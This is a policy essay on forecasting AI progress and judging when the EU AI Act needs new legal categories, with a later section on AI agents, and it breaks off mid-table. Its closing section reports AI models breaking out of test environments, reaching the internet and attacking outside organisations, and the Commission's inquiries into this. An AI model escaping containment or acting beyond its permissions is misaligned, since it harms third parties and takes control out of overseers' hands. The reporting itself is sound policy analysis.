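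Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected AI to match top virologists around 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so within months of the survey, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute's memo on the study shows that 59% of the experts reported experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Their expertise in viruses did little to help them predict the pace of AI, so a regulator might do better to ask virologists what an ability would lead to and AI researchers when it will arrive.

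In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also assembled a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, to survey about once a month. Repeating questions shows how fast expert opinion changes, and forecasters can be scored early on questions that resolve soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away because scores on near-term questions indicate whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight. However, in the 2022 tournament, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on risks by 2100.

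AI has repeatedly advanced faster in mathematics than forecast. *The AI Risk Spectrum* recounts that mathematicians offered FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems released in November 2024, as their best guess at what would stump AI, and that within months OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 25%. Forecasts about famous open problems are harder to compare with events. Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) links to a question on when an AI "operating independently" will settle one of the Millennium Prize problems and have the result pass peer review. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. But a proof that people helped with, or that no journal has yet reviewed, would not resolve the question. The official date may therefore fall well after the ability arrived, and a legal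 trigger with similar wording would have the same delay.

### Forecasts that expected too much

People who follow AI closely have sometimes expected faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had found reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by that August. GPT-5's time horizon was just over two hours. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, the best score on a coding benchmark reaches 85% by late summer. In August, a reader replying to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* pointed out that the actual best score was 75%.

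Some of the same forecasters have since moved in the opposite direction. In August 2026 the most bullish *AI 2027* author gave even odds that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected it in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They changed their forecasts after an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic to a degree they called "very unexpected". Forecasts that shift by more than a year within three months are hard to legislate around, though the shift also shows forecasters responding to evidence, as they should.

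The 2022 tournament's overestimates of progress were in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

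Predictions about the use of AI have failed in similar ways. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals were still short of radiologists long after that. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by 2020, but Tesla did not open its first small service until 2025. These were remarks by individuals, one of them selling the product, so they are weaker evidence than a scored tournament. But as with hydrogen and carbon capture, somebody had to build equipment, win approval or reorganise a workplace before the technology could spread.

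### From benchmarks to uses and harms

Lawmakers create legal categories in response to what people do with a capability, so regulators need forecasts of use and harm as well as forecasts of test scores. The two kinds are hard to compare fairly because forecasters have seldom put forecasts of use and harm in a form that anyone can score. The AI questions resolved so far in the 2022 tournament concern benchmarks and other measures of progress.

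Some forecasts cannot be checked soon enough to be useful. At 0.3% a year, the epidemic in the biorisk study would happen about once every 330 years, and at 1.5%, about once every 67. A few years without an epidemic would be consistent with either estimate. The fivefold increase may be a sound judgement, but it rests on the experts' reasoning and has no track record.

Benchmark scores also overstate how well models do useful work. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. In METR's November tests, the models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks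 from Epoch AI's daily work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models that lead its benchmark index.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the size of this gap by comparing time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with the length of the tasks that models complete inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based figure for the best models in September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes. When Naam compared each company's internal figure with the benchmark-based figure for the same model, the ratio fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The benchmark-based figures are reconstructions, not METR's own measurements. Naam also answers several objections, including that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone and that Anthropic, which has published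 less data, may be far ahead. Even if he is wrong by a factor of ten, a regulator who reads a 26-hour horizon as 26 hours of dependable office work will expect effects on jobs too soon.

However, people can do harm with an AI model before it is reliable enough for any employer. A tool that makes fake nude images can fail most of the time and still ruin someone's life, and a fraudster can discard the attempts that don't work. For harms like these, the benchmark date may be too late.

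The EU's two additions to the AI Act show that a forecaster could date a capability perfectly and still know little about when the public would start using it. The gap was 79 months from DeepNude to the Grok scandal and 29 months from GPT-3 to ChatGPT. ChatGPT then spread very quickly because anybody with a browser could try it, whereas hydrogen plants and robotaxis could not spread like that.

On this evidence, forecasters predict the dates of benchmark results better than the dates when capabilities come into use, mainly because organisers can score benchmark forecasts and learn which way they err. In 2021 and 2022, most forecasters expected benchmark results later than they came. Errors about use have gone both ways. A plausible rule of thumb is to expect delays where a use needs hardware, permits or new working habits, and very little warning where a company can add the feature to a product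 people already have.

People have been fairly good at predicting future uses of AI when they didn't have to give a date. The 2018 notice named deepfakes, and a critic of the AI Act's 2021 draft foresaw that people would use language models as therapists. Someone could have turned either prediction into a forecast with a date and a probability, such as the chance that a tenth of adults would use a chatbot for emotional support by 2025. We could then have checked its accuracy, and the people drafting the law would have had a more definite claim to debate.

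### Questions that nobody asks

Each of these methods starts from a question, and nobody writes a question about a capability or use they haven't thought of. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* describes a version of this problem for benchmarks, where nobody can forecast the scores of much later models because the tests hard enough to challenge them do not exist yet. Time horizons avoid this by putting different tests on one scale, but only for the kinds of task that METR thought to include.

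Horizon scanning is the usual remedy. Organisers ask people from many fields to report early signs of change, such as an odd product, a striking laboratory result or a new type of complaint. They merge duplicates, rank the rest by likelihood and consequence, and discuss the top of the list before publishing it. They repeat the exercise, often every year. The *AIxBio Horizon Scan* from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, collects experts' views on what AI can already do in biology, the main trends, and the abilities they expect within three years. Each expected ability can then become a question in a forecasting tournament.

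The 2018 notice on emerging technologies was in effect a horizon scan, and its aftermath shows the method's weakness. A scan produces a long list without probabilities, and officials who can't rank dozens of candidates may act on almost none. The list also depends on who takes part. Engineers will report new abilities, but staff at a women's shelter or a fraud hotline are more likely to notice a new abuse.

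Organisers can easily check a scan's quality a few years later by seeing which serious harms were missing from its list. Costanzi and Koblentz did something close to this when they checked the chemical weapons schedules against the published literature. A scan of this kind finds things that already exist somewhere on a small scale, but not things that have left no trace. In 2021, it would have found both DeepNude and GPT-3.

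The European Commission's first annual review found some recorded incidents that matched no ban or listed use. Forecasters could estimate how many incidents in the next review will fit no category, and how many of those will involve serious harm, without knowing what any of them will be. They would base these estimates on the trend in past reviews, but there has been only one review so far.

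## Estimating whether a new legal category will be needed

A regulator who knows when an AI capability will arrive still has to judge whether people will use it widely, whether it will do serious harm, and whether existing law deals with that harm. The European Commission makes this judgement every year for the AI Act's lists of bans and high-risk uses. Its first review, published on 20 May 2026, was based almost entirely on harm that had already happened.

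### The first annual review

The EU AI Act gives no criteria for adding a ban to Article 5, so the European Commission inferred two conditions from the purpose of the law. To be banned, a new or emerging practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights without falling under an existing ban, and other EU legislation must not already address it. For high-risk uses, the Commission applied the two conditions in Article 7, which require a use to fall under an existing area heading and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed.

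It began by consulting governments in May and June 2025 through subgroups of the AI Board, where national authorities coordinate their work on the Act. Most of those present saw no reason to change either list. One government suggested banning AI systems that develop malware, and two raised specific high-risk uses, such as deciding applications for firearms licences.

A public consultation that summer drew 547 responses, including 150 from companies, 56 from civil society organisations and 5 from consumer organisations. Just over 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and around 20% proposed additions to the high-risk list. The Commission assumed that everyone else considered the lists adequate, including people who left the question blank. But the consultation covered the high-risk rules in general, so many of these respondents may have taken part to comment on something else.

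The Commission also sorted the 3,791 incidents from the OECD's database, which software compiles mostly from press reports, into six groups.

| Group | Share of incidents | Examined further |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act's scope, or sufficiently covered by other EU law | Almost half | No |
| Likely covered by the product safety laws in Annex I | About 10% | No |
| Likely covered by the transparency duties in Article 50 | Not given | No |
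| Hypothetical risks that had caused no harm | Not given | No |
| Related to the bans in Article 5 | About 20% | Yes |
| Related to the high-risk areas in Annex III | About 10% | Yes |

The shares are rough because the database gives only short summaries, which often left the Commission unsure how to classify an incident. The last two groups contain about 760 and 380 incidents. Many of these matched an existing entry, such as police use of facial recognition to identify suspects. Others, such as cameras that detect traffic offences, did not seem risky enough to list. Sexual deepfakes, scams and political disinformation stood out among the rest.

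None of the six groups suits a harm that resembles no existing ban and fits no area heading. The Commission would probably have put such an incident in the first or fourth group and not examined it further. The method could therefore find unlisted uses and practices similar to those already banned, but it was poorly suited to finding a missing area heading or a law that regulates the wrong object. The consultation partly made up for this by drawing attention to AI companions.

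The review sensibly left hypothetical incidents out of its count of harms, since press reports of what might go wrong are weak evidence. But Article 7 also covers potential harm, and the review had no other step for estimating future harm.

The Commission flagged eleven areas, if overlapping suggestions are counted together, and found a potential regulatory gap in one, sexual deepfakes. The other ten were malware, self-help and companion chatbots, official licensing decisions, emotion recognition in settings such as migration, manipulative design, scams, essential services, debt collection, critical infrastructure and political disinformation. The review does not mention AI agents or AI-run research.

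Most of the reasons for waiting concerned timing. No authority could enforce the bans until August 2026, the high-risk duties had not begun, and the Commission had not finished its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a Portuguese government summary, also cites the lack of reported breaches of the bans, which is to be expected when nobody was enforcing them. The Commission wrote that it could evaluate the bans properly only once they had applied for at least a year. They had applied for 15 months when it published the review, but the review's evidence was about a year old.

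One of these reasons no longer applies. Enforcement of the bans was due to begin on 2 August, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Another will apply for longer because the high-risk duties now start in December 2027, so the Commission could give it again for leaving Annex III unchanged in the reviews due in 2026 and 2027.

The European Commission does not seem to have published its second review by early December 2026, although the next assessment was due that year, according to the first. The Commission's accounts of two November meetings, *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) and *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, do not mention it. But officials have started to discuss what the first review left out. Both meetings discussed recent incidents and the automation of AI research, and members of the forum, which advises the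 Commission, were offered AI agents as one of two topics. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable models, has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that breached containment, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

### Estimating the need in advance

A forward-looking review would start from a capability and estimate how likely it is to need a new legal category before one could be in place. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Commission will have to assess and quantify risk whenever it updates Annex III.

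One workable method splits the question into four, since different people know the answers. The forecaster first describes the capability precisely enough for somebody to check later whether it has arrived, and then estimates:

1. the probability that the capability arrives by a given date
2. the probability that people use it at scale, if it arrives
3. the probability that it causes serious harm, if people use it at scale
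4. the probability that no existing law attaches adequate duties to it, if it causes serious harm

Multiplying the four gives the probability that the law will need a new category:

P(need) = P(arrival) × P(use | arrival) × P(harm | arrival, use) × P(no law | arrival, use, harm)

The vertical bar means "given". The formula is exact if each estimate assumes that the answers to all the earlier questions were yes. The estimate of harm should also assume that nobody creates a new category in the meantime. Otherwise, expecting a good law to prevent the harm would lower the estimate and make that law seem less necessary.

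Debt collection shows how this works. Respondents to the consultation reported that energy, telecoms and financial companies increasingly use AI to collect debts. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Question | Illustrative probability | Who might know |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027, will an AI system negotiate repayments by phone as successfully as experienced collectors, in a published test of at least 500 calls? | 0.8 | AI researchers |
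| If so, will such systems handle a tenth of consumer debt calls in the EU by the end of 2029? | 0.7 | Companies that buy or sell them |
| If so, will authorities in at least three member states document serious harm by the end of 2030, such as people paying debts they did not owe? | 0.5 | Debt advisers and consumer groups |
| If so, will existing law have left that harm without adequate duties? | 0.6 | Lawyers |

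The product is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.17, or about one chance in six.

Lawyers may disagree about the last question even when the model is already on the market. One example is ESM3, a model for designing proteins. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to reduce the danger that their models help someone make a biological weapon. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) concludes that ESM3 does not seem to fit this category under the current rules, because of ambiguities in the Act and a narrow interpretation in the Commission's non-binding guidelines. A forecaster might put the fourth probability for a similar model at 0.8 instead of 1, because the Commission could rewrite its guidelines without legislation and a court could read the Act more broadly.

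The Commission considered the risks of malware sufficiently covered by existing EU law, including cybersecurity legislation and a directive on attacks against information systems. But it wrote that other EU laws "inevitably approach issues from different angles". A law that punishes the attacker may not require the software's maker to test it first, so forecasters should write down in advance which duties they would consider adequate.

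### How high the probability has to be

Whether a 17% chance justifies a new category depends on what the category would cost and what it would prevent. Suppose that it costs C whether or not it proves necessary, in compliance work, officials' time and useful products that never reach the market. If it proves necessary, and its duties apply in time, it averts a loss L. Without it, the expected loss is p × L, where p is the probability that the law needs it. Creating the category is worthwhile if

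p × L > C, which is the same as p > C / L.

C is the cost of a false alarm, since a category that turns out not to be needed prevents no harm. Meteorologists use the same rule, known as the cost-loss model, for decisions such as gritting roads. If gritting costs a tenth as much as the damage ice would cause on untreated roads, the council should grit whenever the chance of ice is above 10%.

For the debt collection example, suppose that a false alarm would cost a tenth of the loss that a timely category would avert. The probability of 0.17 is above 0.1, so the Commission should act. If a false alarm would cost a quarter of that loss, 0.17 is below 0.25, and the Commission should keep monitoring and repeat the estimate as evidence comes in. (Some people prefer to subtract the category's own cost from the loss it averts. The threshold then becomes C / (C + L), which is 0.09 in one case and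 0.2 in the other, so neither decision changes.)

People who seem to disagree about a forecast may really disagree about C / L. Neither C nor L is easy to estimate, but a few things clearly affect them.

Adding an unnecessary category costs more if the category is hard to remove. The European Commission should therefore count many years of compliance costs when it considers adding a high-risk use. An American 0Y521 classification expires after one year, so it costs much less and can be justified even when it is less likely to be needed.

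L includes only the harm that the category would prevent. If automated debt collection did €1 billion of harm and the new duties stopped a fifth of it, L would be €200 million. Regulators who count all the harm will create too many categories.

The rule is least helpful for catastrophes. A large enough loss can justify almost any category, even when the loss is very unlikely, so a campaigner could win every argument by naming a bigger disaster. It helps to ask how much of the disaster the proposed duties would prevent, but the answer may be little better than a guess.

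The opposite extreme is to require proof of harm before acting. This means waiting until p is close to 1, which makes sense only if a false alarm would be nearly as bad as the harm itself. The Commission's first review was closer to this extreme. Its caution has a legal basis, because a use must pass the equal-risk test whatever the calculation shows, and a company could challenge a poorly supported listing in court. But the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, so an estimate of future harm can be part of that test. In the example, the first three probabilities multiply to 0.28, the chance of serious harm. The Commission could combine that figure with the severity of the harm and compare the result with the least risky use already on the list. The fourth estimate corresponds to a separate criterion in Article 7, on how far existing EU law already deals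 with the problem.

Officials can use the same figures to rank candidates. For example, they could have ranked the 45 technologies in the US Commerce Department's 2018 notice by p × L − C, the expected benefit of a category minus its cost. Even crude numbers would have given them a place to start.

### Allowing for lead time

A legal category can prevent only harm that occurs after its duties take effect. Suppose forecasters think that, if debt-collection systems cause serious harm, there is a 25% chance it will happen before December 2028. The Commission thinks these systems could fall under an existing heading, so it could probably list them by delegated act. If that took 18 months, it would have to decide by June 2027 to be ready by December 2028. If the systems fitted no existing heading and legislation took 36 months, it would have had to decide by December 2025. Misjudging whether an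 existing heading covers the systems could therefore make the decision seem due next year when it is already overdue.

A legal category created late may also miss products already on sale. Under Article 111 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), high-risk systems on the market before December 2027 come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Companies update AI products often, so the exemption may not last long for most of them, but it could give providers a reason to avoid changes large enough to end it.

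A category that arrives late is worth less, so delay also raises the probability needed to justify it. If half of the loss would come before the duties begin, L falls by half and a cost ratio of 0.1 rises to 0.2. A probability of 0.17 then no longer justifies the category. Regulators can respond by starting earlier or by using a faster legal instrument.

Regulators can start drafting a category early without committing to adopt it. Drafting costs far less than compliance, so it may be worthwhile even when the probability that the category will be needed is too low to justify adopting it. If the Commission had a draft definition of debt-collection systems and evidence of their risks ready, it could wait longer for better forecasts and still meet the deadline.

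### Errors in the chain

Small errors compound quickly when they are all in the same direction. If each of the four probabilities in the example were really 0.1 higher, the product would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.30. If each were 0.1 lower, it would be 0.08. The Commission should act in the first case and monitor in the second, whether the cost ratio is 0.1 or 0.25.

Long chains of estimates tend to come out too low, partly because people forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Someone thinking of today's systems might put the chance that automated debt collection causes serious harm at 0.3. They might say 0.5 if they first imagined a world in which such systems made a tenth of all calls. Using 0.3 instead of 0.5 lowers the product of the chain from 0.17 to 0.10.

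People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 1. If ten steps each have a true probability of 0.99, the chance that all ten happen is 0.90, but a cautious forecaster who says 0.9 for each gets 0.35. Splitting one step into several can also make the final estimate too low. For example, a forecaster might split the harm step into the chances that the system makes bad demands, that staff fail to notice, and that debtors suffer serious loss. If they said 0.7 for each, the harm step would fall from 0.5 to 0.34, and the final estimate to 0.12, without any new evidence.

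A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same result. Debt-collection systems might do serious harm without handling a tenth of all calls. If the chance of that were 0.1, this route would add 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.6 ≈ 0.01. That is a small correction here, but it would matter more for a tool that helps make weapons, since a single user could do the damage. For such capabilities, the forecaster should skip the question about scale.

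A vivid scenario can also bias the estimates upwards, because psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, though it cannot be. A reasonable precaution is to keep the chain to about four steps and have a second group estimate the final probability directly. If one group says 0.17 and the other 0.5, they should find out which step they disagree about before anyone uses either number.

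### What past delays suggest

Earlier cases give a rough idea of how long new legal categories take. The table gives the time in months from the first public warning and from the event that prompted action.

| Case | First warning | Event | New rules | Months from warning | Months from event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI (EU) | November 2021 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | August 2025 | 44 | 32 |
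| Sexual deepfakes (EU) | June 2019 | Grok, January 2026 | December 2026 | 90 | 11 |
| Novichok agents (OPCW) | 2009 | Salisbury, March 2018 | June 2020 | About 130 | 27 |
| AI chips (US) | November 2018 | No single event | October 2022 | 47 | – |
| Chips modified to avoid the rule (US) | – | A800 on sale, November 2022 | October 2023 (announced) | – | 11 |

The delay from the event ranges from 11 to 32 months, with a median of 19. A forecaster could use this as a first estimate of lead time, although it is based on only four cases from three institutions.

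Nineteen months is probably too short for a category based on a forecast alone. The interval includes the time legislators spent deciding what to do, which an early start could save. But each of these events also created pressure to act, and a regulator relying on a forecast would lack that pressure. Technical standards can add further delay. By the dates European Parliament Research gives, the first standard for the AI Act's high-risk systems appeared 41 months after the Commission requested it.

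The table also makes the delays look shorter than they are, because it includes only gaps that have closed. The gaps that take longest to close are the most likely to be missing. The 2021 warning about chatbots as therapists, for example, has no final delay to record, because the Act still has no category for most of these chatbots.

The table is even less useful for estimating how often warnings turn out to be right, because people remember the warnings that came true. After almost any disaster, someone can find an article that predicted it, but few people collect articles that predicted disasters that never happened. Choosing the cases afterwards also makes the original warnings look clearer than they were.

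Lists that officials made in advance are a better guide, since they include the candidates that never needed a new category. If AI chips were the only one of the 45 technologies in the 2018 notice that needed a new control, the rate would be about 2%. If five did, it would be 11%. Someone who gave each of the 45 a probability of 0.17 would be predicting that seven or eight will need a category, and should be able to say roughly which.

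The Commission's eleven flagged areas could serve the same purpose. One of them, sexual deepfakes, doesn't count as a successful forecast because legislators had agreed on a ban before the review appeared. If the Commission now published a probability for each of the other ten, with rules for deciding the outcomes, anyone could score its forecasts in 2030.

### Needing a category and getting one

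The probability that the law will need a category is different from the probability that legislators will create it. Creating one depends on whether a suitable bill is open, whether a scandal breaks and how hard an industry resists. The EU needed rules on sexual deepfakes well before January 2026, but in December 2025 a forecaster could reasonably have predicted that it would not ban them within a year. Governments also create categories that never bind anyone, such as the American control on model weights.

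Suppose, for illustration, that debt-collection systems have a 17% chance of needing a new legal category, and that the EU would have a 20% chance of creating the category in time if it were needed and a 3% chance of creating it if it were not.

| | Category in place in time | No category in time |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | 3.4% | 13.6% (miss) |
| Not needed | 2.5% (false alarm) | 80.5% |

A perfectly accurate prediction market on whether the EU will create the category would put the probability at about 6%. An official who took that as the probability that the category will be needed would underestimate the need by a factor of nearly three, and at a cost ratio of 0.1 would wrongly decide to wait.

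Forecasting sites are likely to ask whether a law will pass rather than whether one is needed, because public records only show the former. Forecasters who want to estimate need can fix a rule beforehand. They might say that a category was necessary if, by the end of 2030, authorities had recorded at least 50 cases that meet the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Three lawyers who took no part in the forecast would then decide whether any existing duty should have prevented those cases. Their answer would still be a matter of judgement, but the forecasters could not change the rule afterwards.

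No such rule can show whether a category was needed if it is created in time and works. If the EU listed debt-collection systems in 2028 and little harm followed, the duties might have prevented the harm, or there might have been little to prevent. Forecasters could then look at countries where companies use the same systems without such duties.

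## Autonomous agents

Companies already sell AI agents that write software, answer customers and run errands for individuals. The uncertainty is about how much harm agents will do and whether existing law deals with it. No duty in the EU AI Act refers to agents, so whether the Act deals with such harm depends on how its general concepts apply to agents.

### One errand under the AI Act

Suppose a woman in Lyon tells her agent to arrange a weekend in Lisbon for under €600. The agent reads her calendar and email, compares flights, pays with her stored card, writes to a hotel and emails her friends the arrival time. One company trained the underlying model, and another built the agent and sold it to her.

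Article 3 of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent meets every part of this definition, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The European Commission reaches much the same conclusion in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, because an agent typically combines a general-purpose model with an interface, which together make a system. It wrote that it could only say "typically" because people use "agent" for different things. Its preliminary views raised questions about whether agents always qualify, according to MLex's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*. That doubt probably matters for unusual cases, such as a bare model that a programmer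 connects to a few tools, and not for a product like this one.

The company that trained the model has duties whatever task the agent is given. If the model counts as posing systemic risk, the company must assess and reduce those risks. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others have signed a voluntary Code of Practice, which they can use to show that they comply. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that the code requires signatories always to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also test how a model behaves both as part of an agent and when answering single requests.

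These duties suit dangers that could spread through society, but they do little for the woman in Lyon, because one emptied bank account is not a systemic risk. The model's developer also cannot fully anticipate the tools and permissions that another company will give the model. The company that built the agent does not normally take over the developer's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, it becomes a model provider only if it retrains the model with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

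The agent's builder is instead the provider of the system. Article 50 requires it to disclose that the agent is an AI, probably even to a hotel clerk who reads the agent's email. Its heavier duties depend on whether the agent is high-risk, and Annex III's list of high-risk uses does not include travel booking. Nannini and colleagues mapped nine common types of agent to the laws that apply. For a personal assistant they list mainly Article 50 and data protection law, whereas an agent that screens CVs has the full set of high-risk duties, even if both run on the same technology. The Act's drafters intended this difference, since ranking a CV wrongly usually does more harm than booking the wrong flight.

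The agent's legal classification becomes unclear if, a week later, the woman asks it to rank the applicants for a job at her small firm. Ranking job applicants is a listed high-risk use, but the provider sold her a general assistant. Gardhouse and colleagues say it is unsettled whether the provider's description determines if the system is high-risk. They welcome the draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026, under which a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible.

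A provider that properly excludes high-risk uses avoids the high-risk duties. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who changes the system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes its new provider. On a strict reading, a small-business owner who gives the system such a purpose in one typed sentence could have to provide risk management and technical documentation for a system she cannot inspect. The original provider would not have to help her if it had clearly ruled out such a change.

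The Act also places duties on deployers, the people and organisations that use a system under their own authority, except for personal use. The system has no deployer when the woman uses it to arrange a weekend away, but her firm is the deployer when she uses it for hiring.

The Act fits agents worst on human oversight. Article 14 requires that people can monitor, override and stop a system, but it applies only to high-risk systems. Nothing in the Act requires the builder of an AI travel agent to make it ask before paying, cap its spending or record what it did. Extending Article 14 to such agents would not solve the problem. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) point out in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that a stop button works only if there is a safe state to return to, and a sent email cannot be taken back. Requiring the user to approve every step would remove most of the benefit of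 using an agent.

Other laws cover part of what is left. EU payment rules usually make a customer confirm an online card payment, and data protection law applies to the contents of the inbox. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, will apply in full from December 2027. A new product liability directive treats software as a product from 9 December 2026, but it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not compensate someone whose agent bought the wrong tickets.

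### Are the existing definitions enough?

The Commission's page on agents concludes that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are "sufficient to cover AI agents". It lists the rules that therefore apply to them: the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, the transparency duties, the high-risk duties where relevant, and the rules on models. It calls these views preliminary.

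There is a good argument for this position. Nannini and colleagues think legislators deliberately left "agent" undefined in order to regulate systems instead of architectures, which saves them from rewriting the law whenever engineers find a new way to build systems. A category for agents would also put a meeting summariser in the same class as a tool that screens job applicants, and it would need a boundary that the industry itself cannot draw. The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software was also defined by how programs work, and it took four years to fix. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the Act, told Reuters in October that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle. She rejected the complaint that it is out of date, since it already requires risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring (Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems*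 (2026)).

Gardhouse and colleagues reply that the Act rests on three assumptions that do not hold for agents: that a provider can say at the time of sale what a system is and does, that the system's risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each duty can go to a person or company with a clear role.

The main example is a small shop that Anthropic had Claude run in its office. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. It once offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. A later version did much better at Anthropic, then lost more than $1,000 at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The sums were trivial, but the test at Anthropic had given little indication of how the system would behave at the *Journal*.

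The EU AI Act's high-risk duties fit agents poorly even when they apply. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but accuracy can only be measured against a correct answer. A credit score can eventually be checked against whether the borrower repaid. Gardhouse and Oueslati give the example of an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, fairness and fraud prevention, a task with no single correct result. Data rules written for a fixed training set are also hard to apply to an agent that gathers personal data as it works. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. An agent used in recruitment can therefore face requirements it cannot meet, while one in a travel app can be regulated too little.

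The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that the Act applies to agents, but they differ over whether its duties are adequate. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the technical standards to address agents explicitly and the AI Office to explain what model providers must do about loss of control and harm from several agents interacting. They do not ask for a new category, and both changes could happen without legislation. Kolt and co-authors are more pessimistic about rules built around separate models and systems, and argue that policymakers will have to change course soon.

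The Commission's scientific and ethics advisers also took a middle position in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (November 2026). They found that traditional guard rails are no longer enough, but recommended enforcing the existing Act rather than replacing it. They called for stronger testing and oversight where AI is highly autonomous or its actions are hard to reverse. These two features describe the danger of a personal agent better than any of the eight area headings.

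### Models that broke out of tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. By September, Anthropic had counted four such incidents. Its testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt by them to hide their actions.

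Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained about the OpenAI case that "we learned of it from a corporate blog" (The Next Web). On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

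In late August the European Commission asked more than 30 AI companies about their safety and security measures. OpenAI and Anthropic then handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

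The investigators' strongest legal basis is probably the systemic-risk duties in Article 55, which extend to risks from a model's development. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Lawyers doubt this because the Act excludes research and testing before release.

The exclusion has limits that may help the Commission. It does not cover tests on a model that is already on sale, and one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released to selected partners in June. It also does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, so a test that escaped by accident may not count as one. The separate duty to secure a model protects the model from thieves and attackers, but was not written to protect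 other companies from it.

Agents outside the laboratories have also caused trouble. The table includes three cases that Gardhouse and Oueslati describe, along with the duties that would have applied if everything had happened in the EU.

| Incident | Duties most likely to apply | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Models from OpenAI and Anthropic enter outside systems during tests (disclosed from July 2026) | Assessing and reducing systemic risks; reporting serious incidents | Research exclusion; a break-in may not meet the definition of a serious incident |
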